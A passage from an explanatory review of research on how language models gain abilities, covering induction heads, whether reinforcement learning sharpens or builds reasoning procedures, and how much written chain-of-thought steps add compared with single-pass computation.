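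Within a single training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. In the checkpoint before the jump, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with the patterns those heads had after it. This recovered most of the gain without changing any weights. Apparently, the rest of the network could already use the information, and only the means of locating it was missing. This would mean that a sudden ability can come from a new connection between existing parts, as the composition view suggests.

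The experiment has a weakness similar to that of the arithmetic repair experiment. In a copying task, a pattern that points at the right earlier token almost supplies the answer. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt.

### Whether the new circuit replaces older ones

Even when a known circuit explains a sudden improvement, the circuit may only add a skill rather than consolidate existing heuristics. It would be evidence of consolidation if older mechanisms for the same predictions lost influence as the new circuit formed, as memorized answers did during grokking.

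*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports such a change in a small transformer that had to label an item by finding a matching example in its input. The model first learned to choose at random between the labels in the input. Its loss then fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. Early in training, first-layer heads also contributed directly to the answers, perhaps through simple associations between tokens. By the end, removing their direct contribution lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

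The evidence from BERT is more mixed. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the model learned another strategy for lowering its loss, and learned it sooner than it otherwise would have. They conclude that the two strategies compete. Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps, although the advantage faded with longer training. Their estimate of the complexity of the model's internal representations fell steeply just before syntactic attention appeared, as consolidation would suggest, but then rose until the grammatical abilities appeared.

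In ordinary language models, induction heads can't replace most of what a model has learned, because copying doesn't help when nothing in the text repeats. Copying can even make predictions worse. In the Harry Potter passage, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads, because they now predicted "Dursley" again. An induction head carries out a general algorithm for continuing repeated sequences, but it is a heuristic for the broader task of predicting text.

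## Does longer reinforcement learning build general procedures?

After pretraining, developers often train language models by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check. This greatly improves the models' mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about why. RL may build new procedures, or it may only *sharpen* the model, making it use its existing procedures more often.

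### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. An automatic check then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, without scoring the individual reasoning steps. In mathematics, the check compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests.

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and GRPO scores each one against the others:

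advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one has −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model can therefore improve on a hard problem only if it sometimes solves it or learns something useful from other problems.

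### Why researchers allow hundreds of attempts

When an RL-trained model solves a problem that the base model (the model before RL) got wrong, the base model may still be able to solve it occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

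1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high score at large k, the number of attempts allowed, is therefore a sign that the model already had the ability, even if it rarely used it.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and RL produces a model that always solves one and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 50%, but with 256 attempts it falls from 99% to 50%.

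Pass@k can also overstate ability, because a model sometimes reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. No finite number of failures proves that an ability is absent.

### Evidence that RL sharpens existing abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. Of 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

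Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. The results were similar on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Longer training widened the gap. These are the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on new mathematics problems:

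| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k at every k, so the test can detect when training expands a model's abilities.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL, when it always chose its most likely next token, but right afterwards. The base model could already solve these problems some of the time. In 64 sampled attempts at each, it solved all 29 at least once, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%.

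In a similar model, much of the early gain came from how the model presented its answers. RL mainly strengthened internal features linked to arithmetic symbols, step breaks and answer markers. Under a grader that required the right format, adding these features to the base model's activations raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the RL model's 17.5%. But another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the longer run also improved reasoning somewhat.

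In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual token choices behind the gain. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 per answer. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model usually did, produced about a third of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules made answers worse, so the benefit depends on which token is used and where.

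These few tokens can still reflect a large change in the model. The researchers had to run the RL model at every position to find them, and each token taken from it influenced everything the base model wrote next. With 256 attempts, the base and RL models solved almost the same share of problems (61.6% and 61.4%), while the combination solved 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't establish whether RL creates reasoning that the base model could not produce.

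### How rare successes become common

If RL can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes succeeds, its effect should depend on how often a new behaviour succeeds during training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on a text game. The player must open a chest with one of two tools. The usual tool works 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed and only the other tool works. After the usual tool fails twice, it is better to switch.

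The researchers varied how often players switched at that point in the pretraining games. When players switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, the model learned to switch in 21 of 30 RL runs. When they switched in at most 1 in 232, it learned to switch in none of the 90 runs, and RL made switching even rarer.

The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won, calculated from the base model before RL began. A run with about 35 expected groups had an even chance of learning to switch, while one with 10 had a 10% chance and one with 80 had a 90% chance. When the researchers multiplied the training budget by four to eight, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level, where every shorter run had failed. So the same algorithm that sharpens old habits in a short run can establish a new one if training continues for longer.

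The new habit was also fairly general. Across nine pairs of obstacles and tools, the model learned to switch for none of the pairs in 138 of 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers suggest that pretraining had already produced a mechanism shared by all the pairs, but they did not look inside the models, which had at most 85 million parameters.

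#### A sudden jump in programming puzzles

Rewarding a model for partly correct solutions can help it reach its first fully correct ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created DELTA, a set of programming problems that includes puzzles in a language they had invented. In one type of puzzle, the model has to write a program that accepts robots carrying a particular sequence of coloured tape. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and it made no progress when RL rewarded only complete solutions.

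The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed. After about 100 steps, they switched back to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly another 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the Qwen model was still failing its training problems before the jump, so unlike the networks that grokked modular arithmetic, it had no memorized answers to replace. The long delay fits the idea that a model must succeed with a new method enough times before it learns to use it reliably. Strict scoring probably also made the jump look more sudden.

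Partial credit did not always work. On a harder type of puzzle, the success rate stayed at zero throughout.

### Better steps and new combinations

A model can also become able to solve long problems just by making fewer mistakes on each step. As with exact-match scores, accuracy on each step compounds, so a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time, and one that gets each step right 70% of the time solves it 17% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that such a change amounts to a new ability.

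In one study, researchers used RL to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. On these newly solvable problems, the average success rate rose from 0 to 60%. The success rate on a whole problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps. The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some skills they had before the training.

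Whether these abilities count as new depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. A model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, but a 92% chance in 1,024. With a larger k, the same model could appear to have had the ability all along. The experiment also gives little reason to think that the models learned a new procedure for combining steps, since RL trained them only on single operations.

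ProRL, a 2025 study, found that prolonged RL expanded what a model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model did poorly, according to Sun and colleagues. Yuan and others reported the same year that RL can teach a model to combine simple skills it already has.

The results depend heavily on the training examples. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. Training on pairs improved performance on chains of three. For a model with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy was 69% after training on pairs and 40% after RL on single problems. For one with 30 billion, it was 78% and 58%. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended this skill to longer chains only if the model had already seen some two-part examples during supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions). Without them, RL brought no improvement,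 even though the model had the individual skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

*OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports that models trained by RL on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that required both. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising features such as gravity and moving walls separately, their model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before RL. They suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can join existing modules without a new strategy. The model still scored close to zero on motions that required a different kind of solution.

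*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of operations, which suggests that they reused partial solutions. But they learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)). A fully general procedure would probably depend less on where the brackets are.

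### A task in which every step can be checked

Researchers rarely know whether a method that appears in an ordinary language model after RL was already in its pretraining text. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by training a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an invented grammar. The grammar has 20 letters and rules for expanding a letter into a longer string or contracting the string back into the letter. Its pretraining data consisted of random chains of these expansions and contractions, with one rule applied at each step.

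In the RL task, the model had to contract a string to a single letter. It received a reward if its answer had the right format and ended with the right letter, even if some of the steps broke the rules. Suppose the rules contract dff to b, ae to c and bc to a. The model could then reduce dffae in several valid ways:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| One rule at a time | dffae → bae → bc → a |
| With a *macro* step, which performs several contractions in sequence | dffae → bae → a |
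| With a *parallel* step, which performs independent contractions together | dffae → bc → a |

The pretraining examples contained no macro or parallel steps, but the model needed such steps above difficulty 1 because it could write only 256 tokens. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but is one step too long at difficulty 2, two steps too long at difficulty 3, and so on up to difficulty 5. RL used only the three easiest levels.

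The base model made 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved ten problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After RL, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The base model's failure in 1,024 attempts is stronger evidence than failure in 128 would be, because even a problem with a success rate of 0.3% has a 95% chance of being solved within 1,024.

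At first, RL mainly made the model better at applying the original rules, so a study that stopped after a few thousand iterations would have found little except sharpening. Macro steps became more common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps near iteration 12,500. Parallel steps became more common later still. The model kept discovering new macros, but by the end most of the macro steps it used had appeared at earlier checkpoints.

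#### Why imitation of successful attempts fell behind

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but soon levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules.

The reason is that a successful attempt can contain a bad step. Ignoring some details of the algorithm, GRPO makes a type of step more common if

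(share of successful attempts that contain it) − (share of failed attempts that contain it)

is positive. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The difference is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning never uses the failures, so it copies the shortcut along with the rest of the successful attempt.

#### What pretraining had to provide

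The researchers also varied how strongly the pretraining examples favoured contractions over expansions. When the preference was weak, RL never reliably produced macro or parallel steps. To test whether the model had been trained on too few contractions, they built another dataset with more contractions overall but fewer in a row. RL still failed to produce these steps reliably. Pretraining apparently had to include long runs of contractions before RL could compress them, much as composition during pretraining depends on simpler skills.

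#### The same test in a language model

The shortcuts in the grammar could be memorized strings, so Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying Boolean circuits. They replaced the names of the operations with unfamiliar symbols and taught the model the symbols' meanings through examples that removed one operation at a time. They then trained it using RL with a limit of 128 tokens.

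Within 16 attempts, the RL model solved 27 out of 40 circuits where the one-at-a-time method was one step too long, 20 where it was two steps too long, 6 where it was three and 4 where it was four. Before RL, the model rarely solved any of these within 1,024 attempts. The researchers also tested how far each shortcut carried over to new circuits, in which X and Y could stand for any expression. "Xor" means that exactly one of two values is true.

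| Shortcut | Did RL problems require it? | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The shortcuts worked with new variables, so the model had learned more than fixed strings. It also extended them to a related case that training never required. The first three shortcuts all remove a part whose value never changes, since Y xor Y is always false and Y xor not Y is always true. The model never used the last shortcut, which relies on a different idea.

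### A library of shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplied the components and RL combined them into procedures. This is good evidence against the claim that RL only makes complete solutions more frequent. But much of the difficulty came from the length limit. With enough space, the original rules could solve every problem in the grammar, so the model learned through RL to produce shorter solutions to problems that its existing method could in principle handle.

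The result is also the opposite of consolidation. Applying the original rules one at a time is already a general procedure, and RL added special cases that made it faster. In the grammar, each macro is narrow because it covers one particular string, but it is built from the original rules and the model reuses it across problems. The Boolean shortcuts are broader, but the complete failure on the last one suggests that the model learned several related methods instead of a single procedure for simplification.

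Composition fits best of the four outcomes, because the model's shortcuts are related but no single algorithm replaces everything else. The chest game result is closer to a single general rule, since most successful runs learned to switch everywhere at once. In both studies, however, the researchers inferred the method from the models' behaviour. They did not establish whether the network kept its old mechanisms, shared parts of them or replaced them.

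### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in training length, in the tasks they use and in how many chances they give the model from before RL.

| Study | Task | Length of RL | Attempts per problem before RL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mathematics | 450 steps | 256 | Base model solved more |
| Zhang and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 460 steps | 256 | Almost equal |
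| Wang and colleagues | Invented algebra | 100 steps | 128 | 22.6% of unsolved problems became solvable |
| Sun and colleagues | Invented programming language | About 550 steps | 128 | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Invented grammar | More than 12,500 iterations | 1,024 | RL model solved levels the base model never did |

Step counts aren't directly comparable across the studies because the models and batches differ. But training length can't be the whole explanation, since 100 steps were enough in one study, while pass@256 was still falling after 450 steps in another.

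The type of task probably matters more. A base model has seen a lot of ordinary mathematics, so it already has many partly reliable methods that RL can improve. Invented tasks leave more to learn, and they let researchers train on many problems that need the same method. Sun and colleagues point out that in a large mixture of problems, a model rarely gets repeated chances to solve any one type of hard problem. If the chest game is representative, longer training helps most when a useful method already works occasionally and the training set has enough problems where it can work again.

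If researchers allow the model only a few attempts (a small k), they can miss a rare ability, and if they allow very many, they can credit it with an ability too unreliable to be useful. A model whose success rate rises from one in a thousand attempts to one in two may have learned no new method, but it can do much more in practice.

There is little public evidence on these questions from training at the scale of the leading laboratories. The largest models in these studies have 32 billion parameters, and the most detailed evidence about new procedures comes from a small transformer and a 4-billion-parameter language model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would take models beyond what their base models can do. To test this on a frontier system, researchers would need access to the model as it was before RL and to checkpoints from the run, and they would need to know enough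 about the pretraining data to choose tasks that are new to the model.

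## What models can work out with and without written steps

If language models carry out general procedures mainly in text, they should manage only a few dependent steps when they have to answer immediately, and many more when they can write out their work. The procedures they write out should also work on unfamiliar problems.

### Chained sums inside a single pass

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on short chains of addition and subtraction modulo 23, such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b". The network had to give the value of c without writing out the values of a or b. Training problems had one to five steps.

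When every training problem listed its steps in the order of calculation, the network learned to work through them internally. It solved all the new problems of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. The researchers also changed the early numbers in a way that left an intermediate result the same. Patching in activations from after that point had little effect, so the later steps were using the intermediate result rather than the original numbers. The network lost its ability completely when the researchers stopped each token from attending to anything before its own step.

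The researchers then shuffled the order of the steps in the training problems. The new network got only about 40% of five-step problems right, even when the test listed the steps in order. Its accuracy depended mostly on how many steps subtracted a variable:

| Variables subtracted in a five-step problem | Accuracy, steps listed in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |

Random guessing would score about 4%. Lin and colleagues conclude that this network adds up the numbers with the signs they have in the text. In the example above, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. If the second step is b = 3 − a instead, the correct answer is −1, or 22 modulo 23, but the shortcut gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15. Subtracting a variable flips the sign of every number that went into it, so a network that skips the intermediate results would have to work out whether each number's sign flips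 an odd or even number of times. This is a parity problem, which is hard for networks to learn.

More varied training therefore produced a narrower method, although variety usually makes shortcuts less reliable. A likely reason is that shuffling also makes the general method longer, because the network must first find the step each variable comes from, which is always the previous one when the steps are in order.

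Four large language models from 2024 showed the same weakness when they had to answer three-step problems directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on problems with no subtracted variables to about 30% on problems with two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain its failures.

### A two-step question in seven sentences

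Lin and colleagues trained their small network only on these problems. Ordinary text gives a model much less practice at combining facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested what models learn from such text, using 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then lists three more people and whose birth year each one shares. The model has to complete the birth year of someone in the second group. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and choosing among the three years at random scores 33.3%.

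Without unrelated text in the prompt, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of chance on the two-step question. Those transformers scored about 50%, as a model would if it followed the link a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text. All the models found a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time without the unrelated text. With it, the transformers still did, but models that use a fixed-size memory instead of standard attention fell to between 72% and 98%. Results on the two-step question were similar for other facts and wordings.

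The failure probably comes more from the training data than from the model's design. In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu included examples of multistep lookup throughout training. A transformer with under 100 million parameters, modified to mix information between neighbouring tokens, quickly became almost perfect at the task. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends including such examples early in pretraining.

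This counts against a strong form of consolidation, in which enough varied text leads a model to a general procedure for combining facts. One trillion tokens were not enough to produce even a reliable two-step version of that procedure. But these are base models, much smaller than the leading ones, and developers train larger models on more text and on many worked problems.

### How much writing adds

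Written steps should help most on problems where each step depends on the one before. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* tests this on three models, with 800 questions from each of several benchmarks. The models had to answer within a few tokens in one condition and could write up to 2,048 tokens in the other. The benchmarks include GSM8K, which consists of school word problems that take two to eight steps, and MMLU, where most questions ask for a fact.

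| Model | GSM8K, direct answer | GSM8K, written steps | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 84.4% |

Without written steps, the larger Qwen model solves more word problems than the smaller one, but far fewer than the smaller one solves with them. Within a benchmark, direct answers became less accurate as problems needed more sequential steps, while accuracy with written steps hardly changed. Some of the high MMLU scores may come from questions in the models' training data, so the small gains from written steps there are weaker evidence that those questions need no steps.

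Written steps didn't help every model. On short programming tasks, they raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 23 points but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's by 29. Models write a program one token at a time, so they could do some of their working in the program even when they answered directly. Still, the smaller model's drop suggests that writing steps helps only if a model is good at choosing them.

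### Minutes without writing, hours with it

For frontier models, researchers can measure the difference in terms of human working time. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated this for easy competition math problems that models had to answer immediately. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3.5 minutes, and the frontier had been doubling every nine months. The human times are themselves estimates by Claude Opus 4.5, which used written reasoning to judge how long a typical AIME participant would need for each problem.

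The horizon is far longer when models can write, run programs and correct their work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

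If the nine-month trend continued, the horizon without written steps would have reached about eight minutes by November 2026. The horizon with written steps, twenty-seven hours, is about 200 times as long. At these rates, the ratio would double every six months.

This ratio is only a rough guide, because the estimates come from different subjects and different ways of timing people. The longer tasks also involve tools, so writing isn't the only advantage. Nor do equal ratios of human time represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If mathematics follows the same pattern, an increase from 3.5 to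 8 minutes could reflect only a small improvement in what models compute internally. But most of the gap lies above 30 minutes, where human time was a better guide to difficulty.

Even with these uncertainties, the difference fits externalization well, because model depth has grown slowly while the amount models can write has grown much faster. The horizon without writing has also been rising, so models have been getting better at using the layers they have.

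### Is the written procedure general?

A model that solves problems with written steps isn't necessarily following a general procedure. It might be copying the form of solutions it has seen, which would work only on problems like those in its training data. The best-known arguments for this view come from two 2025 studies.

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero on large ones. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much.

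Critics replied that some of the tests were impossible to pass. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, and at five tokens per move the answer would need about 164,000 tokens, well over the models' limit of 64,000. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. Models could also write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, so they could state the general procedure without being able to carry it out move by move.

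Output limits don't explain the failures on ten-disk puzzles, which need only 1,023 moves. One model typically made its first mistake on these puzzles around move 100, which implies an error rate of about 1% per move. If that rate were constant, a model would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk ones and about 0.003% of ten-disk ones. We would therefore expect a sudden collapse from a model that uses the same slightly unreliable method at every puzzle size.

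The river puzzle is better evidence for heuristics. The same model often went wrong after about four moves on a version that needs only 11. The river puzzle with several pairs is much rarer than the Tower of Hanoi, which is a standard textbook exercise. A general skill at following rules should not depend so strongly on how familiar the puzzle is, although the river puzzle also has more complicated rules.

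These results are for models from early 2025, when METR's horizon was about an hour. Tasks that take people a day contain far more than 100 steps, so newer models must either make fewer mistakes or recover from more of them, but the longer horizon doesn't show which.

#### New objects and new procedures

In the second study, Chengshuai Zhao and others trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what the networks had seen in training. The networks learned to transform short strings of letters by shifting each letter along the alphabet or rotating the order of the letters, and they wrote out each step. They were reliable on combinations of operations they had practised, but usually failed on new combinations and on strings of a different length. Sometimes they wrote correct steps and then a wrong answer. A little further training on the new kind of problem removed most of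 the errors. Zhao and colleagues concluded that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training distribution.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Training a small network on a couple of operations does little to favor a method that works for others, whereas a large language model is trained on many kinds of procedure. Written steps can also help small networks generalize in other ways. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer transformers on facts about 1,000 invented entities. For a tenth of the entities, the training data included individual facts but no questions that combined them. The researchers then tested the networks on questions about those entities.

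| Task | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Find which of three entities has the highest or lowest value | 91% | 96% |
| Put three entities in order | 18% | 92% |
| Put four entities in order | 4% | 83% |
| Follow two relations in sequence | 0% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

Ordinary transformers failed to follow two relations on reserved facts, even after very long training. With written steps, the network generalized within 3,000 training steps. Pengmei and colleagues describe this as speeding up grokking by splitting a hard task into easier ones.

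In the last row, the network wrote the intermediate steps correctly 93% of the time but still couldn't find the entity that satisfied both conditions. Comparing two long lists was apparently too much for it to learn as a single step, and its worked examples didn't break the comparison into smaller steps. Writing out the steps makes a procedure general only if the network can perform each step on new inputs.

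The two experiments are compatible because Pengmei and colleagues changed the entities but kept the procedure, while Zhao and colleagues changed the procedure. The results suggest that worked examples can teach a small network to apply a procedure to new entities, but not to assemble a different procedure.

### Moving written steps into the network

A model may need written steps only while it is learning a procedure. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber fine-tuned models on worked solutions while gradually deleting the written steps, starting with the first. A small GPT-2 model trained this way learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Training on answers alone had not worked beyond four-digit numbers.

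The steps therefore helped the model find weights that it could not find from the answers alone. However, the product has up to 18 digits, and the model writes each in a separate pass. It can still spread the work over these passes, so the result doesn't show that the whole multiplication fits into one.

Another approach, latent chain of thought, replaces written steps with hidden activations. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer transformer that used six latent steps in place of written ones. The same network also learned to write the steps out, and its hidden state just before the answer in latent mode was trained to match the one it reached with written steps.

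The network had to update a number repeatedly, each time multiplying it by the next input, adding 1 and taking the remainder after division by 50. For problems with two or three updates, the researchers could read the true intermediate results from the latent steps. To test whether the network used these results, they stopped the answer position from attending to the latent steps and the markers around them. Accuracy on problems with two updates fell to 3.8%.

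With four or more updates, Liang and Pan could reliably find only the last one or two intermediate results. They attribute this to the arithmetic, in which different numbers can lead to the same result. Suppose the modulus is 50, the current number is either 7 or 12, and the next input is 10. Multiplying gives 70 or 120, which both leave a remainder of 20, and adding 1 gives 21 in either case. This is common with a modulus of 50, so a network can often ignore the early inputs and still be right.

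A prime modulus removes this shortcut. Modulo 53, the same two numbers lead to 18 and 15, and different numbers stay different unless the input is a multiple of 53. With prime moduli, the network's accuracy dropped and the intermediate results largely disappeared from its activations. The researchers found the same pattern on a second task where they controlled how much information each step discarded.

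The network had been trained on complete written steps and had space for six latent ones, but on longer problems it learned a partial method that exploited the numbers. The network was very small, so larger models may do better. Still, the result shows that latent steps may not follow the same procedure as the written steps they replace. It also weakens the case for full internalization, because a model can keep much of its accuracy while losing the general procedure in the transfer from written to latent steps.

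### Whether the reasoning is in the text or behind it

In the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should assume by default that reasoning happens in a model's hidden states and that the written steps report it incompletely. Wang compares this with two other explanations for why written steps help. The model may use the meaning of the text, or it may benefit from the extra computation regardless of what the text says.

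Some researchers argue that written reasoning often leaves out or contradicts what produced the answer. Pengmei and colleagues saw this early in training, when their networks gave correct answers after skipping or contradicting the steps. Wang also cites experiments that used hidden states to predict whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. In other experiments Wang cites, adjusting a few internal features improved reasoning without any written steps.

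The evidence on extra computation is mixed. In some tasks, meaningless filler can replace part of a chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of mostly easy competition problems when answering immediately, and 51% when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved 91%. The filler therefore gave about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did. But filler in the prompt adds only parallel computation, because the model doesn't feed any results back in. Written reasoning also adds sequential depth, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage comes from that depth and how much from the meaning of the text.

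Wang's argument is strongest against treating written reasoning as a faithful explanation. It is weaker against externalization, which requires only that the text carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. Hidden states must compute each step whether or not externalization is right, because no other part of the model can. We should also expect some written steps to be unnecessary when a model can solve a problem in one pass. A model that ignores its text on an easy problem may therefore still depend on it for a long one.

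Wang accepts much of this, agreeing that written steps can be an essential part of the process when a task forces the model to use them, and presents the hidden-state view as a default that further evidence could overturn. Evidence that changes to the text repeatedly affect answers more than comparable changes to hidden states, with the amount of computation held equal, would count against that view. Few existing experiments control the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation together.

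On present evidence, whether a model needs its written steps probably depends on the length of the task. For a question that takes a person a few minutes, the model may have made its decision before it writes the steps. For a task that takes a person a day, a standard transformer can carry out such a long sequence of dependent steps only in its written text or through the tools and files it uses.

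### Choosing the next step

Even when a model writes down its intermediate results, it still has to use its weights to choose each step. This is easy in column addition, where one rule determines the next step. In a proof or a programming project, only a few of the many allowed steps are useful. A model could choose among them with one general skill, such as comparing how much each step would help, or with many habits, each suited to a certain kind of problem.

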